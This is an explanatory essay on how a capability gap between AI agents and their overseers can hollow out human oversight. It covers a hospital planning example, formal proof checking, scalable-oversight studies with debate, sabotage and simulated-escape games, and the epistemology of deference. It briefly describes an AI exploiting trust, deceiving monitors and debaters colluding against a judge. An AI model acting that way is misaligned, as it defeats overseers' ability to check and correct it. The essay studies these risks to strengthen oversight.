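# Power asymmetry between highly capable AI agents and the people who oversee them

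## The problem and the argument in five premises

Organisations increasingly give long tasks to AI systems that work on their own, usually with a person in charge who can approve or stop the work. The European Union's AI Act treats effective human oversight as a primary way of reducing risk (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). This arrangement is easiest to defend when the person in charge understands the work about as well as the system does. When the system knows more and works faster, a power asymmetry can develop, in which people keep the right to decide but the system's proposals determine what happens.

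Suppose the board of a public hospital meets every Thursday to approve the coming week's plan, which sets how many beds each ward gets, who works which shift and which operations have to wait. An AI agent draws up the plan. It reads the admissions records, the surgeons' lists, the staff's leave requests and a forecast of emergency arrivals, tries many thousands of allocations, and sends the board the one that scores best, with a four-page summary. The board's nine members include two doctors, an accountant and a former ward nurse. They would notice a ward with no night nurse, but none of them could have drawn up the plan. They also can't tell whether a different allocation would have served patients better, because finding out would mean redoing the agent's work. The board runs the hospital by law and may reject any plan, but it has approved every one. Waiting times have fallen over the past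 year.

### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and tools. The hospital's planner is an AI agent because nobody tells it which records to open or which allocations to try, whereas a chatbot that answers a single question is not. An overseer is a person whose job is to monitor, approve, correct or stop an AI agent, so every board member is one. A shared institution is an organisation, such as the hospital, where both people and AI agents take part in decisions.

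Human oversight means the arrangements people use to monitor an AI agent, intervene in its work and override it. In the hospital, these are the Thursday meeting, the summary and the board's right to send a plan back. Mitchell and colleagues define the term similarly and warn that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable.

The capability gap is the difference between what the agent can work out and what its overseers can, in a given kind of task. It varies by task, so the hospital's agent may be far better than the board at fitting nurses to shifts and much worse at judging whether the town would accept the closure of a maternity ward. Deference means accepting another party's judgement in place of one's own, without checking the reasons for it. Patients defer to surgeons every day and are mostly right to. The board defers when it passes a plan because earlier plans turned out well.

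Organisational economists distinguish formal authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. The hospital board has formal authority over beds and staff. But if it passes every plan as written because none of its members can judge the alternatives, real authority lies elsewhere. The agent may hold it, but so may the company that built the system or the manager who chose the agent's targets.

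Capability is the ability to work out what to do, and it often exists without power, the ability to bring about an outcome. An agent with a perfect plan for the hospital's beds changes nothing if nobody carries out the plan. A board that doesn't understand scheduling, on the other hand, could close a ward tomorrow. A capability gap therefore doesn't create a power asymmetry by itself. The agent's better answers also have to be put into effect, which in the hospital happens through the board's approval.

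Democracies already delegate decisions to bodies that know more than they do, such as central banks. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this works because the legislature or electorate can monitor the body, assess its performance and take the mandate back. He is concerned with a far more extreme case, a superintelligence with authority to govern, which would understand the people who delegated to it much better than they understood it. A bed planner has far less capability and authority than that, but the hospital board has a small version of the same difficulty, because it would need some of the capability it lacks to monitor the agent properly.

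### What agents can do at present

The most widely used measure of AI agents is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model should complete with a given reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. The 95% interval on the first figure is wide, from 5 to 61 hours. In May METR added a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Those tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. In November METR published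 an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding, and when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Statisticians have also questioned the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the horizon's doubling time is stable to within 10%, but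 that a systematic error in the human timings could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Success rates in real workplaces are lower and vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. Part of that difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and insiders can be much quicker. But Hong's *How good are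 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met its standard for an employee.

In much professional work, the people in charge are probably still more capable than the agents. The problem arises when an agent is strong in a field where its overseers are not specialists. METR compares agents with skilled professionals who have about five years' experience on average, and few hospital boards include a professional bed planner. An agent that is only as good as a competent planner would already be much better at planning than the nine people who approve its plans. It would also be faster, since METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully.

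### The argument

Five premises set out the worry about capable agents and their overseers. The second and third depend on the agent's track record, meaning its past results as far as people could verify them.

1. As the capability gap grows, overseers can check less of the agent's work.
2. An overseer who cannot check the work, and who sees a good track record, often does best to approve.
3. Psychological and organisational pressures push approval beyond what the track record warrants.
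4. Approval without checking gives real authority to another party, while formal authority stays where it was.
5. The skills and staff that people would need to take the decision back then decline.

Conclusion: human oversight can lose its substance while its forms remain.

The conclusion describes a possibility, and how likely it is depends on how strongly each premise holds in a given institution. If premises 1, 2 and 4 hold, real authority will move away from the board even if every member behaves sensibly. Under premise 3, boards will also defer when they should not, and under premise 5, the change will be hard to undo. Evidence that people have no bias towards machines would therefore remove a good part of the danger, but authority would still move away from the board.

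None of the premises depends on what the agent wants. The hospital's agent could be honest and do exactly what its designers intended, and the argument would still hold. Good performance even speeds the process up, because a better track record gives the board a better reason to approve. Harm could come from an ordinary mistake. If the manager who configured the agent told it to minimise the average wait, it might keep postponing a few patients whose operations take all day. The averages in the summary would look excellent, and the board would have no easy way of seeing the problem. A hostile agent would make things worse, since it could exploit trust that an honest one had built up. Rost draws on a tradition in political philosophy on which goodwill would not remove the problem. The republican theorist Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree when someone has the uncontrolled capacity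 to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that capacity is never used. On this view, the board has a reason to care about losing control even in a year when every plan is good. Some writers on AI risk fear the same process across a whole society, which they call gradual disempowerment.

### What would count against each premise

The hospital's auditors could test premise 1 directly by occasionally slipping a faulty plan into the board's papers. If the board caught these plans as often with a very capable agent as with a crude one, the premise would be false for that hospital. It would also be false wherever answers are easy to check, however hard they were to find. The volume of work, though, supports the premise. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them, and overseers often have several agents to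 watch. The Russian technology site iXBT, summarising OpenAI's figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of the company's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. These figures indicate how much there is to review, but not how much of it the researchers review well.

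Premise 2 is a claim about what it is reasonable to do, so evidence about how people behave cannot refute it. Evidence about results could refute it, because if boards that sometimes rejected plans they only partly understood got better outcomes than boards that approved everything, approving everything was not the best policy. The premise would also be much weaker if an agent's good record did little to predict its later performance. Results from a year of normal winters may be almost no guide to how the agent will plan for an epidemic, and the board could verify only the results it measured.

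Researchers have studied people's tendency to approve too much for longer than the other parts of the argument. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice more readily than its reliability in the particular case warrants. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a reprinted Financial Times column, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. That result may not carry over to a boardroom, where members have days to read their papers. Premise 3 would be doubtful if approval in such settings closely tracked the agent's reliability, or if overseers rejected sound proposals about as often as they approved bad ones. Evidence that institutions give reviewers more time as the volume of proposals grows would count against the premise's organisational half.

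Premise 4 is partly true by definition, so it is easy to accept too quickly. A board that reads nothing might still be in control if the agent reliably serves the board's aims. Changing those aims would test this. If the board decided that elderly patients should no longer wait longer than others, and the following week's plan fully reflected that decision, the board would have kept real authority over the ends while giving up the means. Supporting the premise requires cases in which the plans do not follow the board's priorities, or in which the board has come to take its priorities from the agent. Heavy use of AI is not enough to show either. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, attributed most of the recent acceleration there to AI, and still found human researchers in control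 of the process. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the idea behind premise 5, which she called an irony of automation: the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. In the hospital, the planning office that once did this work might shrink from six people to one, and the remaining planner might not have built a plan by hand for years. The clearest evidence against the premise would be an institution that switched off an agent after relying on it for several years and, within a few weeks, was planning as well as it had before the agent arrived. Evidence that a little practice preserves the skill would also weaken the premise. Airlines already encourage pilots to fly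 by hand occasionally for this reason.

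## When people can still check work they could not do themselves

According to Premise 1, overseers can check less of an agent's work as the capability gap grows. Whether that is true depends on the kind of gap. An agent can be ahead of its overseers in speed, volume, knowledge or depth of reasoning, and an institution can do a lot about some of these gaps but very little about others.

A gap in speed between an AI and the people checking its work matters when a decision can't wait. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for nearly 90 years. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach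 to mathematics does not add up* describes mathematicians as still trying to follow the working about two months later. They could take that long because nobody had to act on the proof. A hospital board would need to understand a weekly bed plan in time to act on it.

AI agents can produce more work than people have time to check, even when people could check any single piece. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes The Economist, which expects verification to take years. Adding reviewers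 or checking a random sample would shorten that, but institutions don't always pay for either.

Knowledge is easier to supply. If the board lacks facts or training that somebody else has, it can hire an experienced bed planner for a day a week. Depth of reasoning is harder to supply, because an argument may have so many interlocking steps that a specialist with plenty of time still cannot follow it. OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in the mathematician's sense. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is withholding it until they are convinced it is correct. Premise 1 is most plausible in cases like this, where hiring specialists and waiting may not be enough.

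### Hidden reasons and reasons nobody can follow

An overseer may not know why an agent proposed something because they have no access to its reasons, which Rost calls opacity, or because they have full access but can't follow them, which he calls incomprehensibility. His example of opacity is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it in sentencing, provided they were warned about its limitations. The statistical model inside COMPAS is simple enough for people to understand, but its developer claimed it as a trade secret and the court could not compel disclosure.

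A hospital can deal with much of this by contract. Before buying the agent, it can require the supplier to disclose what the agent optimises and which records it reads. But disclosure does not make the agent's decisions comprehensible. If the agent printed its scores for every allocation it had tried, the board would have all the reasons for its choice and still not understand it any better.

In practice it can be hard to tell which obstacle one is facing. The October manuscripts are public, but in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University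 dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other authors. There is also some opacity, since *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the prompts, and a summary of the model's attempts, for only ten of the proofs.

None of this shows that the manuscripts are incomprehensible in Rost's sense. He points out that a sufficiently diligent reader can understand a judge's 200-page opinion, even if it is difficult, because judge and reader share a cognitive architecture. The manuscripts may well be badly written but still understandable to a patient specialist. Rost expects real incomprehensibility from a superintelligence, whose advantage would come from reasoning that people cannot do. For present systems, poor exposition and lack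 of time probably explain more of the difficulty.

### Why checking is often easier than producing

People can often check an answer without knowing how anyone reached it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. For a large class of problems, known as NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, one party can be much better than another at finding answers even when both are equally able to check them.

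Checking such work depends on having a test that people can apply before they act and that captures what they want. Many claims have no such test. If a plan double-books a nurse, somebody can point to the error, but "no other plan would have been better for patients" is a claim about every possible plan, and a board can't settle it by looking at the plan it has. The claim that a program contains no hidden flaw has the same form. So an overseer may be able to verify that a proposal breaks no rules but have no way to verify that it is good.

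Even in mathematics, checking used to depend on a small number of experts. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company contrasted these problems with short-answer questions and conceded that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A written proof leaves out steps that the author considers obvious, so the reader has to know enough to fill them in.

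### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes much of that dependence. An author, human or AI, writes out the proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step against fixed logical rules. People can then establish that a result is correct even when nobody has understood the proof, which makes this the clearest counterexample to premise 1.

Only part of the October release was of this kind. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, and Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives the figures as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts. The Economist counted far fewer, at 127 papers. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction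 that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to turn out correct or repairable, and he is mainly concerned about the majority that Lean has not checked.

When a Lean proof does exist, people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a hospital wanted a proof that its booking rules never make a patient wait more than 18 weeks. If the formal version restarted the clock every time the hospital rebooked an operation, a computer could certify the theorem even though a patient could wait a year. Reading a statement is much less work than reading a proof, but the reader must know the subject and look up each definition the statement relies on. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal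 statements matched the original problems.

It matters who translates a proof into the formal language that the checker reads. OpenAI published ten earlier results in August. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that people prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that found the arguments, and that the model then formalised them itself. This is harmless for the steps of a proof, because the checker would reject a bad step whoever wrote it. It is more of a concern for the statement being proved, because the checker cannot test whether the formal version matches what the mathematician had in mind.

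A second mismatch can arise between the formal proof and the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this theorem and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because the product is −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct roots. Lean accepted it and the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

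Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler case in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean result needs five, so it is a weaker claim, and its proof is different. They argue that the Lean check is therefore no evidence that the written proof is right, though they don't say it is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

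They also argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't stop a specialist from checking a particular paper. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, proposes an aid that would let readers compare the named lemmas and steps of a formal proof with those of a detailed written one. It is not meant to decide whether the two agree.

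People can rely on a theorem if they have a certificate and have read the statement carefully, but they need more than that to build on it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI models too. If they did, mathematicians could still confirm each theorem but would struggle to judge which problems deserve attention next.

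### Why the hospital plan is different

A computer can certify that a hospital's plan meets certain requirements, for instance that every nurse gets the legal minimum of rest and that no surgeon is in two theatres at once. Hospitals should use these checks, since they spare the board from looking for a whole class of errors. But a plan can pass every check and still be poor, because nobody can write a Lean statement that means "this plan is good for patients".

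The quality of the agent's plans also takes time to show, and the outcomes have many other causes. Suppose waiting times fall in the year after the agent arrives, but in the same year the hospital opens another operating theatre, the winter is mild, and a clinic across town takes over the cataract operations. The board can't tell from the average how much the agent contributed. Some of the harm may also appear only eighteen months later, at a different hospital. The board could learn more from a trial that randomly assigned some weeks to the agent's plans and others to a human planner's. This would take many months, because one week's postponements affect the next, and it would test only the outcomes that somebody had decided to measure.

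Rost sees a regress in that last step. To evaluate an agent independently, people need adequate metrics, and when the gap is radical, the agent may be the only one able to tell whether a metric captures what people value. For a bed planner the regress stops early, because board members know that a year of waiting in pain is a bad outcome. The regress would be harder to stop for an agent advising a ministry on pensions over forty years.

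Premise 1 is therefore too broad. A growing capability gap does little damage when people can define success in advance and test for it before they act. It does much more when success becomes clear only later or when the agent's claim covers every alternative, as is true of much of what boards and ministries decide. In those cases they have to rely mostly on the agent's track record, which is a different kind of evidence from a test of the work itself.

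### A model of oversight across a gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on how oversight weakens as the gap grows. They treated it as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get something past it, and rated both sides on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the overseen system leads by d rating points, the overseer's chance of success is

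1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

When the AI has no lead, 10^0 is 1 and the overseer's chance is one half. When the AI leads by 400 points, 10^1 is 10 and the overseer's chance is 1 in 11. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten.

| Lead of the overseen system (d) | Odds against the overseer | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 | about 3.2 to 1 | 24% |
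| 400 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 1% |

The formula follows from the definition of Elo ratings, so it is not a discovery about AI. The size of d is an empirical question. It compares the overseer's skill at catching with the other system's skill at evading in one particular oversight task. Engels and colleagues relate this skill to general ability by a line with a plateau at each end. Below some minimum of general ability, a player is hopeless at the task and small improvements don't help, as with a toddler at chess. Above the minimum, skill rises steadily with ability. Past a second threshold it stops rising because there is nothing left to gain, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw even if one is much cleverer.

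Premise 1 can fail because of the upper plateau, but also because the overseer has a head start. Suppose that in some task an overseer has a 300-point rating advantage over an evader of equal general ability, because spotting a fake is easier than making one. If the evader instead has 400 points more general ability, all of which carry over into evasion, it leads by only 100 points in the task. The overseer then succeeds about 36% of the time, compared with 9% without the head start. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for oversight methods that give the overseer this kind of advantage and let it gain more from extra ability than the evader does.

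Debate looked the most promising of the four games tested. Two AI debaters took opposite sides on a question and argued for three rounds, each seeing everything said so far. An AI judge, which could not see any source text for the question, then read the transcript and chose a winner. The questions came from four collections, with 20 from each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the capability of the judge or the debaters made little difference.

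Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game of finding the hidden traitor, 10.0% for finding sabotage in computer code, and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer. Debate's rate is close to chance, and it is higher than the others mostly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games.

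All the players were AI models, so these percentages don't measure how well people oversee anything. The models date from early 2025 or before and are far weaker than current ones. Their general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so no two models were 400 points apart. The estimates also allow for a chain of overseers where that improves the odds, and they assume that neither side reaches a plateau. The researchers instructed the overseen models to deceive. A hospital's planner that makes an honest mistake isn't hiding it, so its overseers should have better chances than a judge facing an opponent. The study supports the direction of premise 1 for adversarial tasks, but it doesn't support any particular percentage for oversight by a company's board.

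### Using AI systems to check AI systems

The main reply to premise 1 is that overseers needn't work alone. If the hospital's planner is too capable for the board to check, the board can commission a second agent to attack its plans. Debate and critique both rely on a flaw being easier to check than to find. Nobody on the board could find the weak point among thousands of bookings, but if the second agent reports that the planner has postponed the same three patients four times, a board member can check their files in ten minutes.

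Experiments with human judges give this some support, although the best-known ones predate current models. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated questions about a story that the judge had not read. The judge saw only the arguments and short excerpts that the debaters chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used AI debaters on the same type of question. Its human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that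 they would otherwise have missed.

In both debate experiments, however, the judges lacked only the text, and anyone who had read the story could have answered the questions. The results are good evidence that debate can help judges who are missing information, but weak evidence about whether it can help judges who might read every relevant passage and still not see which side was right.

The usual objection is that an AI helper only moves the problem, because a board that couldn't judge the planner now relies on a critic it can't judge either. The two might also share blind spots or work together. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge. The difficulty is sharper in the chains they study, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each overseer in a chain faces a smaller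 capability gap, which improves the odds of successful oversight in many of their calculations. But oversight has to succeed at every link. If it succeeds 90% of the time at each of three links, the whole chain succeeds 73% of the time, and the people at the start have direct knowledge of only the first link.

How much people have to trust an AI that helps them check work depends on what it gives them. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes lemma and the Lean code. In under four minutes it identified the page, the equation and the lines of code where four derivatives had become five. The three mathematicians could compare the two passages themselves, so they didn't have to trust the model, even though OpenAI had produced both it and the proof. When the writer in Information Age asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the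 October results, it described at least one of the high-profile ones as "a serious hallucination". She could not have checked that verdict without the expert audit the model went on to recommend.

A board should therefore ask its critic for specific faults that members can check, and give little weight to its general opinion of a plan. This works less well when the critic reports no faults, because the board has nothing to check and can't tell whether the plan is sound or the critic missed a problem. Planted faults would test both the critic and the board, but only on mistakes that people know how to invent, and a very capable planner may make other kinds.

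## When deferring is reasonable, and whether it gives a right to decide

If a board can't check a plan and its critic has found no faults, the board has to decide how far to rely on whoever made the plan. According to premise 2, an overseer in that position who sees a good track record often does best to approve. Philosophers have discussed the same problem among people since Plato, who asked whether someone without medical knowledge can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Whether knowing more gives anyone a right to decide is a separate question, even if an overseer does well to rely on an agent.

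### The evidence available to a novice

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts disagree and knows too little to judge between them. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He concludes that novices can sometimes make a justified choice, although their position is often daunting. A hospital board usually has one AI agent and no rival expert to compare it with, so in that respect it is worse off than Goldman's layperson.

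An expert's argument helps a novice directly if the novice can assess its premises and see that they support the conclusion. This is rare because many of the premises are esoteric, Goldman's term for claims that only specialists can tell are true or false. A novice comparing two experts may still notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to speed and polish, since a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are. Polish is even weaker evidence when the expert is an AI agent, because language models write fluently whether or not they are right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a model's visible step-by-step reasoning also encourages people to see it as their intellectual superior and defer to it.

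Agreement among experts counts for something only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem. Suppose expert X believes a claim H, and expert Y agrees. A novice who learns both facts should multiply the odds on H by

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)].

If Y is just as likely to follow X into a mistake as into a correct answer, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence beyond X's. A guru's devoted followers are the extreme case. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, though he accepts that going by the number of people who agree is often a bad idea.

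This point matters for AI agents because a hospital that buys two may be buying the same model twice. Suppose each agent is right 98% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will be wrong in about 1 in 2,400 of the cases where they agree. If the second is a copy of the first, they will always agree, and they will be wrong in 1 in 50 cases. The board can't tell which figure applies just from seeing the agents agree.

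Credentials are also less informative for AI agents than for people. A medical degree is good evidence of a doctor's competence because people who pass the exams usually have many abilities that the exams don't test. AI agents' abilities are less even, as OpenAI's success rates on different research tasks showed. An outside evaluation is therefore good evidence of how an agent performs on the tasks tested, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

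Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they don't face social or economic pressures. At most, this is true of the software. The company that sells the agent has an interest in its reputation, and the manager who chose the agent's targets may want them to look achievable. The board can at least find out about these interests without knowing anything about scheduling.

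Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice who doesn't know the subject seems unable to check an expert's past answers. His solution is that a claim only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right evidently knows something that others don't.

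The hospital can check some of the agent's claims against what happens. By the end of the week, everyone knows whether two wards were expecting the same nurse. But the hospital runs only one plan each week, so nobody finds out whether a better one was available. A long and excellent record may therefore contain almost no evidence about whether the agent chooses the best plan, which is what matters most to patients.

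### Letting another judgement replace one's own

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost explains that Raz's account requires people to be able to assess the authority's track record, but not to understand its reasoning. Linda Zagzebski adapted this account of political authority to belief, and Baril's review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* sets out her central claims. If someone is an authority for me on some question, their belief replaces my own reasons rather than being added to them. If they had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite too. I am justified in treating them this way if I conscientiously judge that their belief is more likely to survive my own reflection than one I worked out for myself. On Zagzebski's view, even thermometers and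 satellite navigation systems can be authorities.

Part of Zagzebski's argument doesn't apply well to AI. She argues that people who trust their own faculties should, to be consistent, trust others whose faculties are similar. An AI agent reaches its answers in a very different way, so the board has much less reason to trust it on this basis. The board's reasons for relying on the agent have to come mostly from the agent's results.

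Lange describes the track-record argument, the standard reply to the worry that it is excessive to replace one's own reasons completely with an authority's judgement when one could give some weight to both. The argument is that if the authority is more reliable than I am, mixing my judgement with its judgement only makes me less accurate.

### What happens when the agent and the overseer disagree

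Suppose an agent and an overseer both answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is fit to go home. The agent is right 98% of the time and the overseer 90%, and their errors are independent.

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 882 | 98 |
| Agent wrong | 18 | 2 |

The agent and the overseer disagree 116 times, and the agent is right in 98 of those cases, or about 84%. An overseer who always defers will let through 20 mistakes, while one who always insists on their own answer will make 100. Overruling the agent in a random half of the disagreements would result in 60 mistakes, three times as many as always deferring. If the agent's accuracy rises to 99.9%, it will be right in about 99% of disagreements.

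Deferring is therefore reasonable in each case, but a policy of always deferring removes the check, because the overseer never changes an outcome. The hospital would get the same 1,000 decisions without the overseer, including all 18 of the mistakes the overseer had spotted.

The overseer could instead treat a disagreement as a reason to look more closely. If a slower and more reliable reviewer examined all 116 disagreements, the hospital would need between six and seven reviews to catch each mistake. With the 99.9% agent, it would need about 112. Reviews become harder to justify as the agent improves, although the remaining mistakes may still be serious.

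Simple deference also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose the agent wants to send a patient home and the overseer doesn't, and that half of all patients are fit to leave. The odds are 98 to 18 that the agent is right. The overseer should still refuse if wrongly sending a patient home is more than about 5.4 times as bad as wrongly keeping one in, which it easily could be. For the 99.9% agent, the threshold rises to 111 times, so only a very serious risk would justify refusing.

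Even if the agent is more accurate on average, the overseer may be the better judge in some cases. A nurse may have heard that the daughter who was going to look after a patient has fallen ill. If the nurse is right 99.5% of the time with this sort of information, she will be right in about 80% of her disagreements with the 98% agent, and she should overrule it, provided she can recognise these cases. If the agent and the nurse tend to go wrong on the same difficult patients, the independence assumption fails and she will catch fewer than 18 mistakes.

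### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

Philosophers who have recently written about AI disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Lange accepts that some AI systems are epistemic authorities, which he prefers to define as sources in a much better position to know, but he denies that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken account of what they know. They may also fail to notice when it becomes unreliable, because it shows none of the hesitation that might reveal unreliability in a human expert. A doctor who drops their own medical reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons.

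Lange proposes that people treat the system's output as a strong reason to weigh alongside their own. They should defer by default, but hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

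The nurse who knows about the daughter's illness is in the last situation. Lange's approach is probably right where people can apply the conditions. But the last condition becomes harder to apply as the capability gap grows, because an overseer who can't follow the agent's reasoning often can't tell what it has considered. Lange's default is still to defer, so his account qualifies premise 2 without refuting it.

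*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions are. This may be correct, but it does little to settle what the board should do, because people are right to rely on thermometers, which have no expertise either.

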